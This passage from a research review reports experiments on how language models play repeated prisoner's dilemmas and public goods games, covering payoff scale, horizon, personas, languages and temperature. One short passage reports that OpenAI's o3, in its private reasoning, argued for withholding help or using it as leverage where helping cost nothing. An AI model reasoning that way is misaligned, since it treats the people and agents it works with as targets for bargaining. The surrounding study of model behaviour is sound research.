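Four of the models responded. GPT-4o switched abruptly from something close to WSLS to something close to GRIM between x = 1 and x = 2. GPT-5 gradually became less forgiving, and Gemini became more likely to defect in the first round. Llama's rate of cooperation after being exploited fell, rose, fell and then jumped to 47 out of 50 at x = 10, where cooperating makes the least sense. Some of the smaller changes could be chance, but the difference between 5 and 47 is much too large for that. Claude gave identical answers from x = 0 to x = 9, then became a tit-for-tat player at x = 10, when it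 stopped cooperating after mutual defection.

Almost none of this would show up in a game between cooperators. From x = 1 to x = 9, the five models chose to cooperate in 2,249 of their 2,250 answers about what to do after mutual cooperation. Apart from Gemini's first move, the higher cost affected only what the models did after a player had defected. An observer watching GPT-4o and GPT-5 play each other at x = 1 and x = 9 would probably have seen cooperation both times and concluded that the payoffs didn't affect either model's choices.

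### Removing the future

The largest change to the horizon is to remove all later rounds. When the prompt described a single round with "no further interaction", Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected 50 times out of 50. Gemini cooperated 8 times, and Llama cooperated all 50 times, even though its choice could not affect a later round.

Claude always cooperated in the first round when there was a 50% chance of another round, and always defected when there was none. Its choice evidently depended on whether the game was repeated, but not on how long it would last.

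One-round defection is also common in newer models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a one-round prisoner's dilemma. All but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected, whereas it had always defected in Pal and colleagues' study, so its play depended on the set-up even in this simple case.

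The last round of a game with a known length has the same incentives as a one-round game. Yet Claude and GPT-4o, which always defected in the one-round game, cooperated in round ten of the games with an announced end. Only GPT-5 defected in that round. At least two features of the prompt could explain the cooperation. The prompt contained nine rounds of mutual cooperation, which may have made another cooperative move more likely. It also didn't state that no rounds would follow, so the models had to infer this from the round number. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations, and it included only one game per pair of models.

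Affonso ran ten-round games with 25 models, including several from 2026, and always told them the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 percent of first rounds, stayed above 54 percent through round nine, and dropped to zero in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to zero in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7 percent of the time in every round, so its rate had little room to fall. People in such experiments typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the final round.

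Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate fell from nearly 100 percent in the first round to 56.9 percent in the last. Affonso interprets the remaining cooperation as a sign that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but allows that the model may just not apply backward induction. The decline may also have little to do with the approaching end of the game, because Opus nearly always retaliates and played only against scripted partners, some of which always defect. A tit-for-tat player facing the same partners would also cooperate less in round ten than in round one, even if it didn't know the game was about to end.

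GPT-5.2, like GPT-5, defected on generous partners in the last round of the games that de Melo and colleagues ran. The three older models they tested responded to reputation, strategy and emotion in the last round much as they had earlier in the game.

These comparisons are meaningful only if the prompt states when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that treated sustained cooperation as a departure from backward induction, even though the prompts never stated when the game would end. When the end is unknown, conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium, so the models' cooperation rates of 0.89 to 0.95 were not evidence of a mistake.

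### One sentence of instruction

Pal and colleagues went back to the original payoffs and added a short, one-sentence instruction before the question. This affected some models more than all the changes to the numbers had.

All five models defected almost constantly when told to "exploit the other agent as much as possible." When told to "try to get more points than the other agent," every model except Llama did the same, and Llama played GRIM. The second instruction changes the objective from scoring high to outscoring the partner. ALLD is a sensible choice for that objective because a player who always defects can never finish behind.

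The effect of adding "Maximize your own number of points" is harder to explain, because the prompt already described the final reward as the player's total points, so the sentence added no new incentive. Claude nevertheless switched from the Forgiver strategy to defecting in all 250 answers. Two copies of Claude playing this way would each get 1 point a round instead of 3. Gemini and GPT-4o also switched to defecting, except that after mutual cooperation they still cooperated 12 and 15 times out of 50, respectively. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation every time.

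The models may have read the sentence as a hint about what kind of player to be. Cooperative instructions had an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. When told "Be a saint", every model except Llama cooperated in all five situations, even right after being exploited.

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o stopped cooperating when a prompt told them to pursue points, which standard theory assumes players already do. A forecaster who knows the payoffs but not the rest of the prompt could therefore be badly wrong about how these models will play.

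### Contributions in a group

Researchers can also vary the incentives in games with more than two players. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model play a public goods game for ten rounds. In each round, each player either kept 10 points or put them into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by a factor r and divided it equally among the three players, whether or not they had contributed.

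A contributor gets back only a third of what its own contribution adds to the pot, so contributing loses points at every value of r that they used:

| Multiplier r | Net loss to a player from its own contribution | Net gain per player if all three contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 0.3 | 19 |

In most rounds, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large all contributed more when the multiplier was higher, in both English and Vietnamese. Contributions started at roughly 40 to 60 percent and declined, more steeply in Vietnamese. Each curve averages only six to ten games, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

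Huynh and colleagues describe the rise as consistent with game theory, but it doesn't follow from the strict version. The players knew the game would last ten rounds, and keeping the points is the better move in each round, so backward induction predicts no contributions at any of the three multipliers. Noisy choice does predict a rise, because a mistaken contribution loses the player fewer points as r rises. With the logit formula and a precision of β = 0.5, a player who considers only the current round would contribute 4 percent of the time at r = 1.1, 16 percent at 2.0 and 46 percent at 2.9. An agent that cares somewhat about the group's total would also contribute more as r rises. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but a forecaster using either would predict the right direction.

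Here too, the instructions affected contributions more than the multiplier did. Each player had a cooperative or a selfish persona, and all three models contributed at most about 2 percent of the time with the selfish one.

### Whether reasoning brings play closer to the payoffs

GPT-5, which Pal and colleagues set to high reasoning effort, was the only one of the five models to find the profitable defection in round ten. Models that reason at length often follow the payoffs more closely in games where one move is always better. In the public goods game that Li and Shirado used, where keeping the money always pays more, GPT-4o contributed less when it reasoned step by step, and also when the experimenters asked it to reconsider its first decision. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. The newer reasoning models that de Melo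 and colleagues tested cooperated almost uniformly where cooperation was the better move, so reasoning doesn't simply make models selfish.

But a model can also reason as if it were playing a different game. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lost nothing by helping others, and unconditional cooperation was the best policy. Yet 39.3 percent of the private reasoning passages that OpenAI's o3 wrote explicitly argued for withholding help or using it as leverage. None of the passages from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. The o3 agents treated the situation as a market in which they should trade favours.

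Repeated games leave more room for this kind of error, because defection gives the higher payoff in a single round but may not over the whole game. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models against scripted partners in games of exactly 30 rounds. Three were reasoning models, and two were instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests without a long reasoning phase. Generous partners always cooperated after the model cooperated, and sometimes after it defected. Extortionate partners cooperated just often enough to make cooperating with them worthwhile, while taking the larger share of the payoffs.

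| Model | Type | Cooperation with generous minus extortionate partners | Drop in cooperation after being exploited, compared with after CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

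Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models comply passively and are easy to exploit, while reasoning models pursue short-term gains. Llama's behavior fits passive compliance, since it cooperated more after its partner exploited it. The division between the two types is less clear, because Olmo, a reasoning model, hardly distinguished between partners.

An agent can also distinguish between partners without following the payoffs. Based on the published probabilities for the strongest extortionist, constant defection against it would earn 30 points over 30 rounds, because it opens with defection and never cooperates after mutual defection. Constant cooperation would earn about 55. The extortionist would earn even more, but an agent maximizing only its own points should cooperate anyway. Qwen's sharp retaliation therefore looks more like reciprocity than an attempt to maximize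 points.

The calculations in Qwen's written reasoning covered only one round. In one example, it called the chance of the partner cooperating p, calculated that cooperation would earn 3p and defection 4p + 1, and chose defection because the second number is always larger. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out how this move affects the partner's next one. The experimenters then added a reminder that maximising the immediate payoff may not lead to the highest total score. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones grew from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. So Qwen could take later rounds into account, but often didn't without the reminder. The reminder had almost no effect on Llama.

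Kundu and colleagues provide more recent evidence that reasoning can make models respond more predictably to payoffs, though only in one-round games. They told each model how similar its partner's decisions were to its own, from 0 to 100 percent. If a partner is likely to make the same choice, a player can treat its own cooperation as a sign that the partner will cooperate too. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, the models they retested mostly adjusted as a formal version of this argument predicts, and they followed its predictions more closely with more reasoning effort. Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity and not at all at 100.

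### How much the incentives forecast

Pal and colleagues elicited strategies from five models in five situations, which gives 25 cases for a rough count of how often a model's more frequent answer changed when the incentives did. Cutting δ from 0.99 to 0.5 changed it in 2 cases (Gemini's first move and GPT-5's move after exploiting its partner). Raising x from 1 to 9 changed it in 7 cases, always from cooperation to defection. Removing future rounds entirely changed the first move of four of the five models.

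A forecaster who assumed that the agents' behavior would not change would thus have been right most of the time, and always for Claude Sonnet 4, as long as the game stayed a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Knowing the payoffs and δ improves forecasts most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first move becomes steadily less cooperative as either becomes less favorable to cooperation. For GPT-5, they help to predict how forgiving it will be after a defection. GPT-4o responded to the cost of cooperation but not consistently to δ. Llama did not respond to δ and responded erratically to costs, so its past play under the same prompt would be a better basis for a forecast.

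The best-supported forecasts for the 2026 models are for single-round games and announced last rounds. Most of these models defect in a single-round game, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 defect in an announced last round against partners they could have kept cooperating with. Claude's 2026 models often cooperate even then. It is much less certain how the 2026 models respond to intermediate changes in δ or in the cost of cooperation, and the five older models differ too much from one another to assume that a new model will resemble any of them.

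## Testing whether agents respond to larger or smaller stakes

In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change how a point-maximising agent plays. To test this on language models, Han and colleagues had copies of the same model play a prisoner's dilemma against each other at ten payoff scales.

### One game at ten sizes

The prompts use an interrogation story where the payoffs are penalties, which Han and colleagues describe as years in prison. Lower numbers are better, so T is now the smallest payoff and S the largest.

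| λ | Defects alone (T) | Both cooperate (R) | Both defect (P) | Cooperates alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

The other seven multipliers were 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nothing else in the prompt changed with λ. Each model played 200 ten-round games at each scale, spread evenly over five prompt languages and four pairings of personas. In English, the persona line was either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish.", and each agent saw only its own. The five models played 10,000 games in all and made 200,000 decisions.

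Every player had a persona and knew which round was last, so the results don't show how agents would respond without a persona or in an open-ended game. Three of the models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) are small models in their families, and the version of Grok 4.20 tested doesn't reason before it answers.

### How much cooperation changed

All five models cooperated more at some scales than at others. The last three columns give the gap between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates, in percentage points.

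| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range, all scales | Range, λ = 0.01 to 1 | Range, λ = 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% at λ = 0.25 | 45% at λ = 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% at λ = 100 | 49% at λ = 0.1 | 9.5 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% at λ = 1,000 | 87% at λ = 0.25 | 19.0 | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% at λ = 0.01 | 68% at λ = 5 | 24.3 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
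| Grok 4.20 | 27% at λ = 0.01 | 91% at λ = 2 | 63.6 | 54.1 | 25.6 |

As the penalties grew, cooperation changed in different directions across the models. Grok and GPT cooperated least when the penalties were tiny, while Qwen cooperated slightly more with tiny penalties than with large ones. Gemini cooperated most at λ = 0.25 and least at λ = 1,000. Claude's cooperation dipped at λ = 0.25, rose, and then gradually fell. Averaging the five models cancels much of this variation, leaving a range of 15.4 points, while the individual ranges average 24.9 points.

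So there is no general rule such as "higher stakes produce more cooperation". Han and colleagues analyzed how average rates varied across combinations of model, language and scale. The effect of scale shared by all models explained 5.8 percent of the variation, while effects of scale specific to each model explained 17.9 percent. When they left out Grok, the shared effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

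In every model, cooperation varied more across small payoffs (λ = 0.01 to λ = 1) than across large ones (λ = 1 to λ = 1,000), even though the second range covers a thousandfold increase and the first only a hundredfold.

Grok's cooperation rate dipped even among large payoffs. It cooperated 88 percent of the time at λ = 10, 65 percent at λ = 100 and 87 percent at λ = 1,000. Interpolating between the rates at 10 and 1,000 would have overestimated the rate at 100 by about 22 points. A similar dip at λ = 0.5, between much higher rates at 0.25 and 1, appears in all five languages. Both dips are far larger than the margins of error. An agent responding to the size of the penalties would have no obvious reason to treat λ = 100 differently from both 10 and 1,000, so these dips look more like reactions to particular numbers.

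The scale affected play in the opening round, before the players had any history to react to. The range across scales in that round was 76 points for Grok, 37 for Gemini, 31 for GPT, 18 for Claude and 5 for Qwen. These ranges are somewhat inflated because one round provides fewer decisions than ten, but any real effect in round one must come from the prompt itself.

### A prediction of exactly zero

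The theory predicts that changing the scale of the payoffs will not affect behaviour, so any systematic change, in either direction, counts against it. Most other changes to incentives, such as lowering the payoff for cooperating, test only whether behaviour moves in the predicted direction.

Ten averages will usually differ somewhat by chance, even if the scale of the stakes has no effect. Judging by the published margins of error, chance alone would spread Claude's ten rates over roughly five points. Han and colleagues therefore used a permutation test. They kept the result of every game but shuffled the labels that say which scale it was played at, then recalculated the range between the highest and lowest rates. They did this 2,000 times. If the scale made no difference, the real range would look like a typical shuffled one. They shuffled whole games because the two players in a game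 influence each other, so their decisions aren't independent evidence.

About four of the 2,000 shuffles gave a range as large as Claude's actual range, and none reached the actual range of any of the other four models. A stricter test, which shuffled labels only among matched sets of ten games, gave similar results.

A test this sensitive can also detect effects that hardly matter. A forecaster who ignored the scale and always predicted a model's overall cooperation rate would typically be off, across the ten scales, by about 3 percentage points for Claude and Qwen, 6 or 7 for Gemini and GPT, and 20 for Grok. Theory is wrong about all five models, but it is badly wrong about average cooperation only for Grok.

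Theories that allow scale to matter do no better. Under the logit formula for noisy choice, play should become more regular as the stakes rise. But the share of players who made the same move in all ten rounds fell from about 46 percent at the smallest scale to 38 percent at the largest (these figures include a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). This isn't decisive evidence against the formula, since a player can follow a strict rule and still vary its moves.

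Han and colleagues also calculated how strategies would spread in a population whose members copy more successful players. Larger payoffs speed up the copying, and constant defection takes over almost completely by λ = 100. In the models' games, the share of play that most resembled constant defection fell from 44 percent at the smallest payoff scale to 28 percent at the largest, mainly because of GPT and Grok. The comparison is loose because the models weren't copying anyone.

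### Personas that work backwards

The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, agents cooperated when told "You are cooperative" than when told "You are selfish". A negative number means agents cooperated more when told they were selfish.

| Model | λ = 0.01 and 0.1 | λ = 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
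| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

At the two smallest scales, where no number in the payoff table exceeds 1, every model cooperated more when told to be selfish. When λ rose to 0.25, this effect reversed for Claude and Gemini and nearly disappeared for GPT. Grok and Qwen cooperated more at every scale when told to be selfish.

Claude's small range is therefore misleading. Its overall rate barely changed between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, from 38 to 37 percent, because two opposite changes almost cancelled out. Half the players had a cooperative persona and half had a selfish one. The published figures imply that the rate rose from about 26 to 47 percent among the cooperative players and fell from about 50 to 27 percent among the selfish ones. Anyone deploying Claude with one fixed persona would see the rate change by more than 20 points, up or down depending on the persona.

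Han and colleagues don't identify a cause, but the models may sometimes mistake small penalties for rewards. Huynh and colleagues noticed that the older Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties in Vietnamese at λ = 0.1. Reading the penalties as rewards turns the game into another prisoner's dilemma with the two options swapped. The option counted as cooperation would then earn 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0, depending on the other agent's choice, so a selfish agent should choose it. This misreading would produce the reversal in the table, but no one has tested whether it happened.

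Qwen and Grok cooperated at low rates when given the persona "You are cooperative," and Han and colleagues suspect the interrogation story is the reason. A suspect under interrogation can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police, and the persona doesn't specify which. If the models took it to mean the police, their low cooperation rates are little evidence of how they would treat a trading partner.

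### Differences between languages

The effect of scale also depended on the prompt's language. For every model except Claude, cooperation rates varied most across scales in English. In English, Grok cooperated 14 percent of the time at λ = 0.01 and essentially always at λ = 10. At the other extreme, Qwen's rate in French varied by only 8 points across all ten scales.

Claude's average again obscures opposite changes in two languages. Between the smallest and largest scales, its cooperation fell from 65 to 40 percent in French and rose from 35 to 46 percent in English. Each rate comes from only 40 games, and chance alone could produce a range of around ten points across ten such rates. The rise in English may therefore be mostly noise, but the fall in French is too large to be mostly noise.

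The Arabic and Chinese prompts list the payoffs as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues kept this contradiction from the published prompts so that their data would match that protocol. An agent that took the stated goal literally would choose the cooperative option for selfish reasons, so differences between these languages and the others may have nothing to do with language. But the contradiction can't explain the main result, because Grok's range exceeds 50 points in each of the three languages with consistent prompts.

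### Four possible causes

Han and colleagues offer four explanations, which could all be partly right, and propose a test for each.

The story, the goal and the persona stay the same as the penalties grow, so they may affect agents' choices less at higher stakes. However, Claude's persona effect stays between 16 and 28 points from λ = 0.25 to λ = 1,000, and at the smallest stakes, where the persona should matter most, the effect is the opposite of what was expected. Removing the story or the persona would show how much they matter.

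The models may also process small numbers differently. Payoffs below 1 are uncommon in text about rewards and split into different tokens from whole numbers, which would fit the finding that the change is concentrated at small scales. In a check on Gemini, writing the payoffs with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point, while going from λ = 0.1 to λ = 1, with three decimal places in both cases, changed it by 9.6 points. Extra zeros therefore explain little of the change, at least for Gemini. Writing the payoffs in words or in scientific notation would test the effect of number format more broadly.

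Developers also differ in how they train their models, after the initial training on text, to follow instructions and behave in certain ways. This could explain why Qwen and Grok respond to personas so differently from the other models. Comparing an open model before and after this later training would isolate its effect.

Finally, the models may have learned from human writing that large numbers signal importance. A prompt that ranks the outcomes from best to worst without numbers would show how much the behaviour depends on the size of the payoffs.

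### Earlier experiments with models

In the precursor to this study, Huynh and colleagues tested the same penalties at λ = 0.1, 1 and 10, in English and Vietnamese, with 40 games per setting. GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku responded weakly and inconsistently.

In an earlier version of their paper, Han and colleagues then tested the same three models in five languages. This time Mistral Large barely responded to the size of the stakes, and they concluded that higher stakes make language models more cooperative. Results from the newer models in the latest version don't support that as a general claim. This is a reason to be cautious about any trend based on three models.

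Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, showed each simulated player several stakes in one conversation. They told the model to imagine being a Japanese student with 100, 200 or 400 yen. The student could keep the money or send it to a stranger, which would double it, and the stranger had the same choice. Each model played all three amounts as one-round games, with 400 simulated players per model.

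| Model | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 59.6% | 63.7% |
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 56.9% | 60.4% | 64.7% |

The order of the questions affected cooperation more than the amounts did, though two of the models seemed to become more generous as the amount rose. Whichever stake came first, the models cooperated most in the first game and least in the third. When Polachek and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing the game, ChatGPT-4.0 stopped cooperating entirely, and ChatGPT-3.5 cooperated slightly less often at 400 yen than at 100. These models are old, but an agent that handles several deals in one conversation could still show the same order effect. In a test that always presents the stakes from small to large, that effect would look like a response to stakes.

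Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, raised the stakes by changing the story from two roommates sharing an air conditioner to two people sharing a life-support system. Solar and Mistral, two small open models, favoured cooperation in the air-conditioner version and leaned towards self-interest in the life-support version. Roberts and colleagues present this as a human-like stake effect, but the payoffs also differ between the versions. The researchers measured how likely each model was to call an option "best" or "worst", rather than having it choose a move. The experiment shows that a graver situation can change a model's preferences, but it doesn't show that larger payoffs do.

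### How people respond to stakes

The human pattern that these models were supposed to resemble depends on how researchers present the stakes to people. When each person sees only one amount, its size usually matters little. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. In the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has to accept, people gave away a slightly smaller share when the sum was larger. In the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, the size of the sum had little or no effect on offers.

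Television game shows offer much larger sums. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) found that contestants on the British show *Golden Balls* cooperated less when more money was at stake. But *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) reviews a study of the American show *Friend or Foe*, which found that the amount at stake, from $200 to $16,000, made no difference to cooperation.

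Yamagishi and colleagues found a much stronger effect when they had the same person play for several amounts. In one experiment, residents of suburban Tokyo played one-round games for 300, 800 and 1,500 yen. Among those who had contributed nothing in a separate game with a single stake, 71.5 percent cooperated for 300 yen, 49.0 percent for 800 and 24.5 percent for 1,500. A second experiment, which Polachek and colleagues later copied, tested students with amounts about a quarter to a third as large. Cooperation again fell steeply as the amount rose, yet the students' overall cooperation rate was close to that of people of similar age in the first experiment. Cooperation therefore depended on how large an amount was compared with the others on offer.

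One proposed explanation for the effect is that people like to think of themselves as moral, and cooperate for that reason when they give up little by doing so. Fear of being exploited can't be the whole reason, because the effect also appeared in players who already knew that their partner had cooperated.

In the games that Han and colleagues ran, an agent saw only one scale of stakes per game, which is when people respond least to stakes. The models still responded, but in different directions and mostly to differences between very small amounts. So they had not simply learned from human writing to treat stakes as people do.

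### Whether numbers in a prompt are stakes

Unlike a person playing for 1,500 yen, a language model doesn't keep the money it wins, so larger numbers in its prompt may not be larger stakes in any useful sense.

People's behaviour sometimes changes when hypothetical money becomes real. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, participants in a dictator game gave away 43.8 percent of an imaginary sum but 33.2 percent when a real dollar was at stake. Real stakes had no significant effect on how much they entrusted to others or contributed to a common pot. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, real payment made people more selfish at £5 but not at £1. Imaginary stakes may therefore be a decent guide to human cooperation, at least for small sums, but a worse guide to generosity.

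A model's choice probabilities depend on its input, so identical prompts produce the same probabilities whether the harness transfers real money or runs a test. Experiments that vary the stakes therefore measure how a model responds to a description of stakes. A deployer might find that reassuring, because a test can reproduce the description exactly.

In practice, a valuable deal usually has not only larger payoffs than a trivial one but also a longer contract, more warnings and perhaps stricter instructions from the user. The study by Roberts and colleagues suggests that such context can affect a model's preferences, but a test that only multiplies the payoffs leaves it out.

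Describing the payoffs as prison sentences can also undermine the multiplication. At λ = 1,000, two cooperating prisoners get 2,000 years each and two defecting ones get 6,000. Both are life sentences, so an agent that takes the story literally has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Only a player who defects alone goes free. The story therefore arguably describes a different game, even though the game is numerically the same. This objection carries less weight at the small end, where most of the change occurred, because the penalties there run from about a week to about five weeks and a shorter sentence is still clearly better.

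### What a forecaster can do with the response

Because cooperation can change with payoff scale, a forecaster can't measure a model's cooperation rate at one scale and rely on the theory to assume the same rate at others. The direction of the effect can differ between models, and a scale between two tested ones can produce a cooperation rate outside the range of the two measured rates. Han and colleagues conclude that studies of models in games should routinely report how much their results depend on payoff scale.

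An odd response to stakes can still be predictable. If a model reliably cooperates 69 percent of the time at λ = 0.1 and 87 percent at λ = 0.25, a forecaster can use those numbers without knowing why they differ. A little evidence suggests that the responses are this stable. Han and colleagues repeated the Gemini games at λ = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the new rates differed from the old by 0.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 3.8 points, which is small compared with Gemini's range of 19 points. But they repeated the games with only one model at four scales, using the same prompts, and nobody has shown that Grok's dip at λ = 100 would recur.

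Measuring the response is also cheap. All 2,000 games for one model cost between about $4 for GPT-5.4 Nano and $67 for Grok, and a deployer who cares about a single language and persona needs to run only a fraction of them. The results on personas and languages strongly favor running the games with the exact prompt the agent will use, because Claude's average over all conditions did not predict the behavior of either its cooperative agents or its selfish ones.

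An operator who writes the prompt can also avoid part of the problem by changing the units, which doesn't change the incentives. The harness can convert every deal into numbers of a size already tested, such as 3 cents instead of 0.03 dollars. This works only while the harness controls all the text, because a message from the partner that gives the sum in dollars would put the untested number back in the prompt.

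## Measuring how random an agent's choices are

An agent that cooperates in half of its test games may in effect be choosing at random, or it may always cooperate when the prompt lists one option first and always defect when it lists the other first. In the second case, a forecaster who notices the pattern can predict every move. To measure randomness, an experimenter has to repeat exactly the same prompt and measure how much the agent's moves still vary.

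Two runs of the same agent in the same game can differ for four reasons:

| Source of variation | What differs between the runs | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random draw of each token | Repeat an identical prompt |
| Numerical differences | Rounding in the model's arithmetic | Repeat an identical prompt at temperature zero |
| Presentation | The labels of the options and their order | Swap them and leave the game unchanged |
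| The agent's own past moves | The record of earlier choices in the prompt | Run the same sequence with and without the record |

Rewording the rules can also change play, but that is a change of prompt and has little to do with chance.

### What temperature does

When a model has to answer with one of two tokens, it computes a score for each, and the software turns the two scores into probabilities. If the first option's score is higher by z and the temperature is T, the model picks the first option with probability

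1/(1 + exp(−z/T)).

This has the same form as the logit formula for noisy players, with the score gap in place of the payoff advantage and 1/T in place of the precision.

| Score gap | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes an agent almost certain to choose an option it moderately prefers, but if two options have nearly equal scores, it could choose either one even at a temperature of 0.1. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the option with the higher score.

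Temperature also changes the average cooperation rate. An agent that scores cooperation 1 point higher than defection cooperates 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and essentially always at 0.1. A tester who used the lower setting would report that the agent always cooperates, but it would defect about a quarter of the time if deployed at the higher setting.

The formula describes a single-token answer. If a model reasons first, a randomly sampled word early in the reasoning can lead to a different argument and choice, even if the final token is nearly certain given the text before it.

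*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) simulated 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of up to 50 rounds with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, at a temperature of 0.1. Against a partner that never defected, the model almost never defected in some games and defected more than 60 percent of the time in others. Chojnacki concludes that even this small temperature can drastically change an agent's strategy. However, the simulations used only one temperature setting, so they can't separate the effect of temperature from that of numerical differences. An early defection also stays in the history that the model reads in later rounds, so a single chance defection could change how it plays the rest of the game.

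Temperature hardly affects other models. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), agents played 15-round games where "split" is the cooperative move. Two of the four models, phi4 and a small Ministral, split throughout most sessions at temperatures of both 0.3 and 0.7, while two Gemma models were less predictable. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures in a game where agents draw on a shared resource. When agents had equal power, both models preserved the resource in every run at every temperature. When one agent had power over the rest, GPT-4o-mini exhausted the resource within a round or two at every temperature. The formula would explain both results if the score gaps in these games were large.

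High temperature is also a poor way to make an agent unpredictable. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared each model's lowest and highest temperature settings. Copies of the same model made the same choice more often at the lowest setting, which helped when the task was to coordinate. When the task was to choose differently from the other player, the models did worse than people even at the highest setting.

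### Why temperature zero still varies

At temperature zero, a model doesn't sample randomly, so the same prompt should produce the same text. For the 2025 Thinking Machines Lab essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He asked a Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

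The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The number of other people using the service at that moment, which the deployer can't see, can therefore slightly change a model's scores. After He rewrote the operations to keep the order the same regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

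Most of these nudges have no visible effect. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran small open models 50 times on the same prompts and compared the probabilities they assigned to each token. For about 90 percent of the tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the runs. The variation was substantial only for probabilities between roughly 10 and 90 percent, which follows from the formula above. If rounding shifts the score gap by 0.1, a probability of 50 percent becomes 52.5 percent, while one of 99 percent moves by only about 0.1 percentage points.

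Fu and colleagues also point out that these differences don't act like temperature. Changing the temperature never changes which option has the higher score, but rounding can reverse the order of two nearly equal options. At temperature zero, such a reversal changes the agent's move.

*M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, reports that setting the temperature to zero greatly reduces variation, and that what remains is limited to the few items where two options are nearly tied. How much this remaining variation matters depends on the length of the answer, because an agent that replies with a single letter has only one place where such a near-tie can occur.

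Randomness has many more chances to change the outcome in a long run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks. For one pairing of model and harness, the standard deviation of the success rate between repeated evaluations was 0.7 percentage points at the usual temperature and 1.2 points at zero. Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread in any of their configurations. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these early differences led to different solutions. An agent that reasons at length before each move is more like these coding agents than like an agent that answers with a single letter, so setting its temperature to zero may not make its moves repeatable.

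### A game that punishes predictable play

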